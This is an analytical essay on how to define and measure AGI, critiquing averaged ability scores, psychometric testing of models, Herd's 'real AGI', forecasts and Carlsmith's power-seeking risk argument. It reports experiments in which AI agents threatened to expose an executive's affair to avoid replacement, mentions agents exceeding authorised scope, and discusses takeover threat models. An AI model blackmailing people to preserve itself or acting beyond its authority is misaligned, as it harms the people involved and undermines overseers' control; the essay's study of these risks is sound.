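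GPT-5's is very uneven. On a scale of 0 to 100, its ten scores, in the order of the table, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. The zero is for memory storage. Fourati asks what would happen if a future model raised that score to 30 and changed nothing else:

| Average | Memory storage at 0 | Memory storage at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 57 | 60 |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 9.7 | 54.2 |
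| Harmonic (p = −1) | almost 0 | 49.1 |

The arithmetic mean hardly changes, while the geometric mean rises more than fivefold. Fourati concludes that small improvements in the weakest abilities can bring disproportionate gains in coherence, or balanced competence.

### A result that depends on the floor

The 9.7 in that table is an artefact. Multiplying anything by zero gives zero, so GPT-5's geometric mean ought to be 0. To avoid this, Fourati replaces every score of zero with a tiny floor, 0.000001. No measurement supports that number, and changing it changes the result:

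| Floor in place of zero | GPT-5's geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39 |
| 0.01 | 24 |
| 0.0001 | 15 |
| 0.000001 | 9.7 |
| no floor | 0 |

Each time the floor shrinks by a factor of ten, the mean falls by about a fifth. Fourati reports a mean of 16 for GPT-5, which doesn't match the stated floor, partly because Fourati works from a total of 58 instead of 57. The scale probably explains the rest of the mismatch. An appendix converts scores to a range of 0 to 1 before applying the floor of 0.000001, which is equivalent to a floor of 0.0001 on a range of 0 to 100. That floor gives a mean of about 15 for the profile above, and 16 if one of GPT-5's other scores was ten points higher.

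The large gain from better memory is also mostly an effect of the floor. Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points, so the smallest improvement they could record would take memory storage from 0 to 10 on the 100-point scale. This alone would raise the geometric mean from 9.7 to 48.5, and going from 10 to 30 would add less than 6, so almost the entire result would depend on whether a grader gave memory no points or one.

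Fourati recommends averaging the results for all values of p from −1 to 1 rather than using the geometric mean alone. This average is 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4. The choice of floor matters much less here, because a profile with a zero scores close to nothing at nearly every negative p with any tiny floor. By my calculation below, the amnesiac system that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, with nine perfect scores and a zero, would get just under 40.

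As support, Fourati points out that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, roughly 10 to 18 percent depending on the version, are closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common unit. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored above 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2, but that is not good evidence that its abilities had become balanced.

### Which weaknesses are disabling

Under a strict rule, the score also depends on how finely the abilities are divided, because each skill a battery lists separately is another chance for a zero. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within each ability too, GPT-5's score for hearing drops from 60 to about 1, because the model got zero for rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart. By the same calculation, a person who understood and produced speech perfectly but couldn't keep a beat or judge a tune would score about 6 out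 of 100 for hearing.

Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, graduated from college and wrote a dozen books. Suppose we gave her zero for visual and auditory processing and a perfect score for everything else. Her arithmetic mean would be 80, but her geometric mean, with Fourati's stated floor, would be 2.5, below GPT-5's 9.7. A measure of general intelligence that ranks Keller below GPT-5 is flawed. Burnell and colleagues avoid this mistake in principle, because they note that a system may not need every kind of perception to behave intelligently.

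Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest component limits its power. The comparison fits only some abilities, just as a car needs a working fuel pump to run but doesn't need a radio. A formula that treats the ten scores alike can't reflect this difference. To identify the essential abilities, we need an argument about which ones the others depend on. Herd offers one when he claims that a system without reasoning, reflection, autonomy or learning would keep getting stuck. If he is right, a sensible rule would set a minimum for each of those four and let strengths offset weaknesses in the rest. The minimums would still need to be justified, but nobody would have to make up a value for a score of zero.

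### Whether abilities rise together

The choice of average would matter little if systems that were good at one thing were usually good at everything. People come fairly close to this. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and Carroll found the same pattern when he reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results for a 1993 book. Because of this pattern, which psychologists call the positive manifold, an average describes most people reasonably well.

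Fourati takes the positive manifold as a sign that abilities reinforce one another, but Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016 that it arises because different tests require some of the same mental processes, so people who are good at those processes do well on all of the tests. Even if two abilities are correlated across a population, a person can have one without the other. Henry Molaison, for example, lost most of his ability to form new memories but kept his reasoning.

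Language models also show a positive manifold. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared 591 models on 12 tests and found that models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and that larger models did better overall. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this study as evidence that models' abilities rise with the computing power used to train them.

That relationship makes the correlation harder to interpret. In a group of people aged from 2 to 20, height and vocabulary would correlate strongly because both increase with age, even though being taller doesn't increase vocabulary. Model size may similarly explain the correlation between test scores. The tests in the study also covered only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, the abilities that text-based training improves most directly. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, seven of the ten scores rose, while memory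 storage, memory retrieval and speed did not change.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores 126.2 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5. These scores are estimates with ranges, and models with similar scores often can't be told apart. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, scores 161.7, with a range from 159.0 to 164.9 that includes Claude Fable 5's score.

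A single number would be a poor summary if results on the benchmarks were unrelated. But the method assumes that each model has one overall level of capability, so the index can't be evidence that such a level exists. The index also reflects only what the benchmarks test. If few of them require a model to remember what happened last week, a model's index score can rise for years while its score for memory storage stays at zero.

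### Whether a test measures the same thing in a machine

Critics of using batteries of psychological tests on AI think they all wrongly assume that a score means the same for a machine as for a person. In 2023, for example, GPT-4 reportedly scored above 100, the human average, on an IQ test. If the assumption were correct, GPT-4 would have had at least average general intelligence, which almost nobody believes.

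Psychologists face a milder version of this problem whenever they translate a test. Before comparing French and Japanese scores, they check that the questions correlate with one another in the same way in both groups. If they don't, equal scores may mean different things. For models, the early evidence is mixed. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor, as in people. But in their data, knowledge merged with reading and writing into one ability, although Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treats them as two and Hendrycks and colleagues score them separately, at 10 points each.

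The working memory scores are a clearer warning that a task may not indicate the same thing in a model as in people. To repeat a list of digits backwards, people have to hold the digits in mind while rearranging them. Children who can hold more in mind also tend to reason better, which is partly why psychologists find such tasks informative. A language model has the list in its context window the whole time. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text but zero for every kind of on-the-spot reasoning, so its success on the task didn't indicate reasoning ability as it usually does in people. The task may have measured little more than the ability to copy text from the context window.

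Tests for people are also limited because they omit what nearly everyone can do, since a question that everybody gets right can't tell people apart. Some of the omitted questions may be just what separates people from machines. DeepMind's newer benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, is meant to cover such questions. It has 544 prompts and was announced on 24 November in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026). According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), it checks whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time and not just once. We rarely ask people twice, because someone who knows on Monday that a dropped bottle breaks will know it on Tuesday, but a model's answers can vary from one attempt to the next. The benchmark measures reliability and doesn't profile the ten faculties.

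Both groups of researchers partly guard against these problems. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions, or replacing them with similar ones, to catch models trained on the originals. Burnell and colleagues want to test each faculty in several formats and estimate the uncertainty in every score. These precautions make it less likely that a high score comes from memorised answers or a lucky choice of format, but they don't establish that the score predicts anything beyond the test. A long record of research links people's test scores to their performance at school and at work, but those findings can't simply be applied to machines.

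Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to find out how each faculty relates to real-world performance. One way would be to give a group of agents both a battery of tests and some months of real work, such as keeping a company's books. If agents with low learning scores kept repeating their mistakes, and agents with low executive function scores kept losing track of their goals, that would be a reason to keep the separate scores. If a single total predicted the failures just as well, there would be little reason to test the capacities one by one.

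## What the definition is meant to clear up in debates on AI risk

Herd wrote his definition to help people argue about AI risk, so it serves a different purpose from a battery of tests. In *Real AGI* he complains that people use "AGI" for everything from existing language models to superintelligence, causing "illusory disagreements".

A disagreement is merely verbal if it exists only because the two sides use a word in different senses. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers suggests testing for this by banning the word and seeing whether the two sides can still state something they disagree about. People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet agree about its size and orbit, so they have little left to argue about once they can't say "planet". But a disagreement about whether a comet will hit the Earth would remain even without the word "comet".

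### A tool or an agent

When Herd first proposed a new term in 2023, a reader replied that it would help more to be precise about what people do and what machines do. The reader wrote that it is misleading to say AI can now design cities. If we say instead that city planners can use a machine learning system to analyse survey data about which streets are safest, the reader argued, people will worry less about robots taking over.

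Herd answered that he would be glad if AI kept helping people in this way and had no goals of its own. He was worried about systems that do have goals, such as one that aims to design a better city rather than just answer the question "How could this city be designed better?" That system might work out that the best design takes an enormous amount of computing power, and that it will get more of it if nobody interferes.

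If the two people in this exchange stopped using the term "AGI", they would disagree little about the planners' software, which both regard as a tool. They might still disagree about whether and how soon anyone will build the second kind of system. Herd's definition helps to separate these questions because readers who know that real AGI includes autonomy won't picture a program for analysing surveys when they see the term.

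He blames the confusion partly on economists and technologists, who tend to assume that AI will remain a technology that people use. This assumption is often harmless for their purposes, because a machine that does a planner's job affects planners' wages in much the same way whether it has goals or only answers questions.

The same confusion came up in February 2026 among readers of *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. One reader asked why it didn't count as agency when AI systems in experiments tried to blackmail their users. Another said they knew of no such experiments, only of credulous journalists, and that a chatbot that produces the words "Free me!" is imitating texts it has seen. But Anthropic had published such experiments in 2025. It gave models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email, and some of them threatened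 to expose an executive's affair to stop him from having them replaced. The second reader's explanation may be right for a chatbot that can only talk, but the question was about agents that could send messages, and these can send a threat whether or not they are imitating something they have read.

### Forecasts of different events

Forecasts of AGI seem to disagree by decades, but many of them date different events. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has two questions about AGI. The one on "weakly general AI" requires a single system that can:

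- pass a Turing test, which means holding a text conversation that judges can't tell from a person's;
- get at least 90 percent on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, where working out what "it" refers to takes common sense;
- do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play.

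The question on the "first general AI system" requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, score highly on exam questions from many fields and on programming problems, and be able to assemble a model car from written instructions.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, instead asks its panel of experts when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Aguilera Briones also cites a survey in which AI researchers estimated dates for two other events, both about human work.

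| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | one system passes four tests, including an Atari game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | one system passes four harder tests, including building a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | most of the panel agrees that AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
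| Survey of researchers, first question | unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| Survey of researchers, second question | full automation of labour | 2116 |

The first three dates don't contradict each other, but none of them is a forecast of real AGI. A real AGI might never handle a model car, and a system could pass the first four tests yet forget everything by the next morning.

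The 2050 date in the table also means something different from the Metaculus dates. The institute's experts gave a median chance of 80 percent that the event would happen before 2100, and 2050 is their median date if it does. The chance that it happens by 2050 is therefore about 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5), and it becomes more likely than not only after 2050.

Still, different criteria don't explain all of the disagreement. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than workers should be able to do every occupation. Yet the survey's median forecasts for the two are 69 years apart. Different, randomly chosen respondents answered each question, so the gap probably comes from how people think about "tasks" and "occupations" rather than from any belief in a 69-year delay.

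People can also agree on which event they are forecasting and still disagree widely about when it will happen. In a LessWrong discussion in November 2023, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil agreed in advance to estimate when AI would be able to do 99 percent of the jobs that were then fully remote. Their median estimates were 4, 13 and 40 years.

### Good behaviour now and later

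In *AI is easy to control* (2023), the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent. They argued that developers can inspect and change every number in a neural network and reward whatever behaviour they want, a degree of control that no parent has over a child. They were also encouraged by how well such methods had worked on language models. Byrnes replied within days that nearly the whole essay would no longer apply if developers trained future AI very differently. He had in mind a system that learns continually, as a brain does.

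Pope and Belrose were reasoning from systems that exist to systems that don't yet exist. Such an argument goes roughly like this:

1. Current models mostly behave as their developers want.
2. Future systems will resemble current ones in whatever makes them behave well.
3. So future systems will mostly behave as their developers want.

Herd's list helps examine the second step by breaking "future systems" into particular changes. Suppose a company watches its bookkeeping agent for a month and finds that it pays only approved invoices. If the agent never changes, that month is good evidence about the next one. If it learns from every day's work, after a year it may have picked up habits that nobody tested, such as paying suppliers before the manager has looked because they complain less. New employees also change after their trial period, but we have long experience of how people change and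 very little of how learning agents do.

This weakens evidence of bad behaviour as well as evidence of good behaviour. The agents that exceeded their authorised scope in 2026 are a reason for concern, but an agent that learned from being corrected might behave better.

The dispute between Byrnes and the two optimists, Pope and Belrose, is substantive. Pope and Belrose could grant that a continually learning system is a different kind of thing and still maintain that rewards and inspection would control it. The definition turns a vague argument about "AI" into the fairly specific question of whether methods that work on fixed weights also work on weights that keep changing, but someone would still have to find the answer by studying such systems.

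### The claim that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature*, argue that current language models are AGI. Chen and David Danks are philosophers, and the group also includes a computer scientist and a linguist. They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

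1. Individual humans have general intelligence, so it can't require anything that individual humans lack, such as perfect reliability or mastery of every field.
2. We infer intelligence in other people from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should treat machines the same way.
3. The evidence comes in three tiers: ordinary conversation, expert performance in several fields, and revolutionary discoveries.
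4. Language models have reached the first two, and we credit many people with general intelligence who reach only the first.
5. So language models have general intelligence.

For the first tier, Johnson, writing for the University of California, mentions an experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the actual people. The second tier includes PhD-level problems and gold-medal results at olympiads.

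Chen and colleagues concede that language models don't set themselves independent goals, and that even coding agents usually wait for a user to start them. But they argue that intelligence doesn't need autonomy, and compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked. Critics also say that language models need far more examples than children do. The reply, as quoted by readers of Daily Nous, is that someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays as well as someone who took one year.

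The chess comparison works as a reply to Chollet, who measures how efficiently a system learns, but not to Herd. Both masters can go on learning, however long they took to become masters. If one loses to a new opening on Monday, he can study it and be ready for it by Friday. The relevant comparison is with a master who can never learn another opening and will gradually fall behind.

It's also doubtful that the conclusion follows from the definition. One reader noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but dismiss the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans. The reader wrote that an alien who talks to us only by radio may be very intelligent without being able to do almost everything a human can. Memory raises a similar problem. People learn new jobs over months and remember what colleagues told them last week, and these are surely cognitive tasks. If "almost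 all" allows a system to be unable to do them, the definition is much easier to satisfy than it sounds.

### Replies about mechanism

Several critics instead attack the second step, in which Chen and colleagues judge machines by their behaviour. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on the same site, asks us to imagine an enormous table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation. A machine that looked up its replies there would pass any text-based test, but nobody would call it intelligent. So behaviour isn't the same as intelligence, and what else we know about the system matters.

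This is hard to dispute as a point about the concept, but we can learn less from it about real machines. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 words, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so anything that exists has to produce its replies in some other way. Maudlin knows this, and cites language models as an example of how an unintelligent system can give good answers without being so large, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the question being argued.

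Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation for what they do, whereas we can explain what language models do as statistical prediction of the next token. He would accept that a machine is intelligent only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour. No machine could meet that standard, because some mechanism accounts for whatever a machine does. Knowing how developers trained a model is also far from knowing how it solves a problem. Anthropic's researchers had to trace Claude's internal calculations to find out how it adds two numbers.

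In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining the term. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations and autonomous pursuit of goals, and that language models lack persistent goals and depend on people to set up and check their work. They are largely right about the history, since the 2007 book did require self-understanding and autonomous self-control. The history doesn't refute a proposal to use the word differently, but Chen and colleagues present their conclusion as more than that.

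Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers even when told the matter was uncertain. In Herd's terms, this is a weakness in self-reflection, and someone looking only at the final ratings could easily miss it. Their claim that models struggle with long tasks is now less convincing. METR's rough estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in the same month as the *Nature* comment, was 12 hours.

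Chen and colleagues disagree with Herd less than it seems. According to Johnson, they think that growing autonomy does not make AI systems more intelligent but does make responsible design and shared governance urgent. Herd could agree that language models are AGI in their sense, and they could agree that a system with goals and lasting memory would be more dangerous. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, explains that people still hear a contradiction because "AGI" makes them think of C-3PO and Commander Data, science fiction robots with plans and personalities. They then take a claim about answering questions as a claim about beings like these.

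### One claim under several definitions

Aguilera Briones tested how much a verdict on AGI depends on the definition. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, he applied five families of definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

The claim could be confirmed only under definitions based on task performance, and only if one accepts the choice of tasks. Economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing workers on a large scale. DeepMind's levels placed the systems at the lowest level, "Emerging". The claim failed under psychometric definitions because GPT-5 had no long-term memory storage, and under Chollet's family of definitions because the best competition entry had solved only 24 percent of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. A sixth position, that intelligence is too bound up with values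 for any single definition, provided no answer.

The claim is persuasive partly because it mixes two of these families. Hendrycks and colleagues use "a well-educated adult" as their standard and require it for all ten abilities. The claim applies that standard only to tasks on which the systems do well.

Aguilera Briones also graded each family high, partial or low on five questions: whether people can test it, whether it requires breadth, whether it states the role of autonomy, whether it specifies whom to compare the system with, and whether its meaning stays stable over time. No family was graded high on all five. A separate audit records who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may change it. The audit matters because a declaration of AGI can affect a company's value, its contracts and the rules that apply to it.

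One person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring. He acknowledges this and asks others to repeat the work. The result held when he grouped the definitions differently, but he designed that grouping too. Some of the evidence is also out of date, since later models do far better on ARC-AGI-2. The main finding doesn't depend much on the scoring, though, because a definition that requires memory clearly excludes a system without it, while one that ignores memory might not.

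Herd's definition would do well on some of Aguilera Briones's criteria and poorly on others. It is explicit about autonomy, but it includes no tests and doesn't say how much of each capacity is enough. Aguilera Briones designed the criteria for public rulings, such as whether a contract has been fulfilled, and acknowledges that other purposes call for other criteria. For example, false alarms can be acceptable if a definition is meant to trigger precautions early. Herd's purpose is closer to early warning, but a warning is still more useful if people can tell when it applies.

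### Four definitions and GPT-6 Astra

The verdicts also differ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a system from late 2026. The table applies four definitions to it. Somebody could adopt the benchmark definition, though the ARC Prize Foundation itself rejects it.

| Definition | Known about Astra | Unknown | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | a language model, with no body for physical work | what share of paid work it does better than people | not shown |
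| Benchmark: human level on ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% in one harness, 62.7% in the other | how much it practised on similar games | yes in one harness, no in the other |
| Psychometric: 100 points on ten abilities | works out unfamiliar games with fixed rules | its score, especially for memory storage, hearing and speed | unknown |
| Herd's: reasoning, reflection, autonomy and learning | gains accuracy from longer reasoning; chooses its own steps within a game | how well it monitors itself; whether it retains what it learns for weeks | unknown |

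Most of the unknowns are measurable, but the last row also depends on how much of each capacity is enough. For example, a harness could save Astra's notes from one week to the next. On a generous reading, a language model agent that reasons, catches some of its mistakes, works alone for hours and keeps notes is already a real AGI, and has been for some time. On a strict reading, it isn't one until it learns roughly as a new employee does. People could therefore argue about whether Astra is "real AGI" just as they argued about whether GPT-4 was AGI.

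### Whether the full set marks the dangerous kind

Herd proposed his term to pick out the kind of AI that worries people concerned about human extinction. This suggests two claims that he doesn't clearly separate. One is that AI with the full set of capacities is very dangerous, and the other is that AI without the full set isn't.

The first claim is false if it covers every kind of catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. A "Pandemic AI" can engineer and produce new pathogens that could start a pandemic. A "Cyberwarfare AI" can plan and carry out complex attacks on power grids, banks or defence networks. Neither needs to hear, write well or know any history, so either could score far below 100 points. They don't need Herd's full set either, since a system could design pathogens without remembering anything from one day to the next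 or examining its own thinking.

An AI that only reasons doesn't need goals of its own because the people using it have them. They can also keep the records, notice when an approach has failed and decide what to try next. Together, the people and the AI already have all four capacities. If we check only the AI for these capacities, we will miss this, although we would correctly conclude that the danger comes from the people and that keeping the system out of their hands would help.

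A single capacity can bring risks in a narrow system too. *Agency in humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of driverless vehicles, which have to avoid accidents in a split second and can't wait for a person to decide. More autonomy therefore means less human control, even in a machine that can only drive.

Risk can also grow gradually as developers add capacities to a general system, without a sudden change when the last one arrives. An agent that acts alone for a day can do more damage before anyone notices than one that stops after every step. If it then starts to keep what it learns, tests from before its release become a less reliable guide to its behavior. Herd predicts a sudden change when the set is complete, because the capacities strengthen one another. People could take this to mean that they are safe until then, but he would reject that conclusion, since he wrote the post partly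 to warn against relying on missing capacities.

The second claim, that the full set makes AI dangerous, also needs qualifying. Nearly every adult has all four capacities, and very few adults endanger humanity. A bookkeeping agent with the judgement and memory of an average bookkeeper would be a real AGI. It might become dangerous if its owner ran a million copies that shared what they learned, or if it kept improving until it was far better than any person. But the danger would then depend on the number of copies or the level of skill, and Herd's definition includes neither.

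### Carlsmith's conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew the line elsewhere in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He was concerned with AI systems that might take power from people, and argued that the worrying ones have three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
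- **Agentic planning.** They make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Their model of the world represents, fairly accurately, what they would gain by getting and keeping power over people.

Carlsmith's second property is close to Herd's autonomy, but otherwise the lists differ. Carlsmith requires a very high level of skill in particular fields but doesn't require learning or reflection. Herd requires both, and sets no particular level for any capacity. A system with fixed weights that is brilliant at strategy could therefore meet Carlsmith's conditions without being a real AGI in Herd's sense, while a system with the cognitive capacities of an average bookkeeper would be a real AGI without meeting Carlsmith's conditions.

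Carlsmith's list is the better guide to which systems could take power now. Herd's may be better for predicting which systems will later be able to, if he is right that an agent that learns and reflects will go on to acquire skills and an understanding of its own situation. The bookkeeper can learn, so it could study military strategy, while the strategist can't improve on what it knew when it was released because its weights are fixed.

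Such systems are also only the start of Carlsmith's argument. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 by multiplying six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
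| Some of them seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six conditions gives about 5 percent, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Only the first condition is about what AI systems will be able to do. Two people could agree on a definition of the dangerous kind of AI, and even on when it will arrive, and still differ greatly on the other five. If one put the third condition at 10 percent and the other put it at 80 percent, and both kept Carlsmith's figures for the rest, their overall estimates would be about 1 and 10 percent.

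### Another definition, or none

A commenter on *Real AGI* called Herd's definition useful and coherent but advised him not to attach it to "AGI", which already had too many competing definitions. The word "real" makes this worse, because it suggests that everyone else's AGI is fake. In 2023 Herd himself had advised against fighting over a term that other people have taken over, because such fights polarise people and rarely succeed. The name "real AGI" goes against that advice, although his term "sapience" followed it. He was open to other names, such as "parahuman AGI", for a system that has the same capacities as people and works alongside them.

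The commenter preferred "transformative AI", a term that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, introduced in 2016. He meant AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term avoids arguments about what intelligence is and covers cases in which many narrow systems together change the world. It suits someone deciding how much money to spend on preparing for AI, because that decision depends on the size of the change.

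The term "transformative AI" would do little to clear up the confusions that bothered Herd. A collection of excellent tools could transform the economy, and so could a population of agents with goals, so the term would not help Herd or the city planners' reader distinguish the two. Forecasters would at least be predicting the date of the same event, but historians might take decades to agree that it had happened. Knowing whether AI is transformative also gives us no information about whether a system will keep behaving well once it can learn.

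People could also drop the umbrella terms and name the property they mean, such as "AI that acts without supervision" or "AI that keeps learning after release". Herd objects that spelling this out in every sentence is cumbersome. That is true when someone means four properties at once, but most of the exchanges above needed only one. Herd and the reader who wrote about city planners needed to distinguish tools from agents, and Byrnes and the two optimists needed to distinguish systems that keep changing from systems that don't. The forecasters needed a date for a particular event, which they had to describe in full anyway.

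A single name for all four capacities is useful if they arrive close together, as Herd expects. So far, learning has lagged behind reasoning and autonomy. While the capacities arrive separately, anyone who asks only whether a system is real AGI will keep getting the answer "not yet", and may miss which of the four it has gained since last year.
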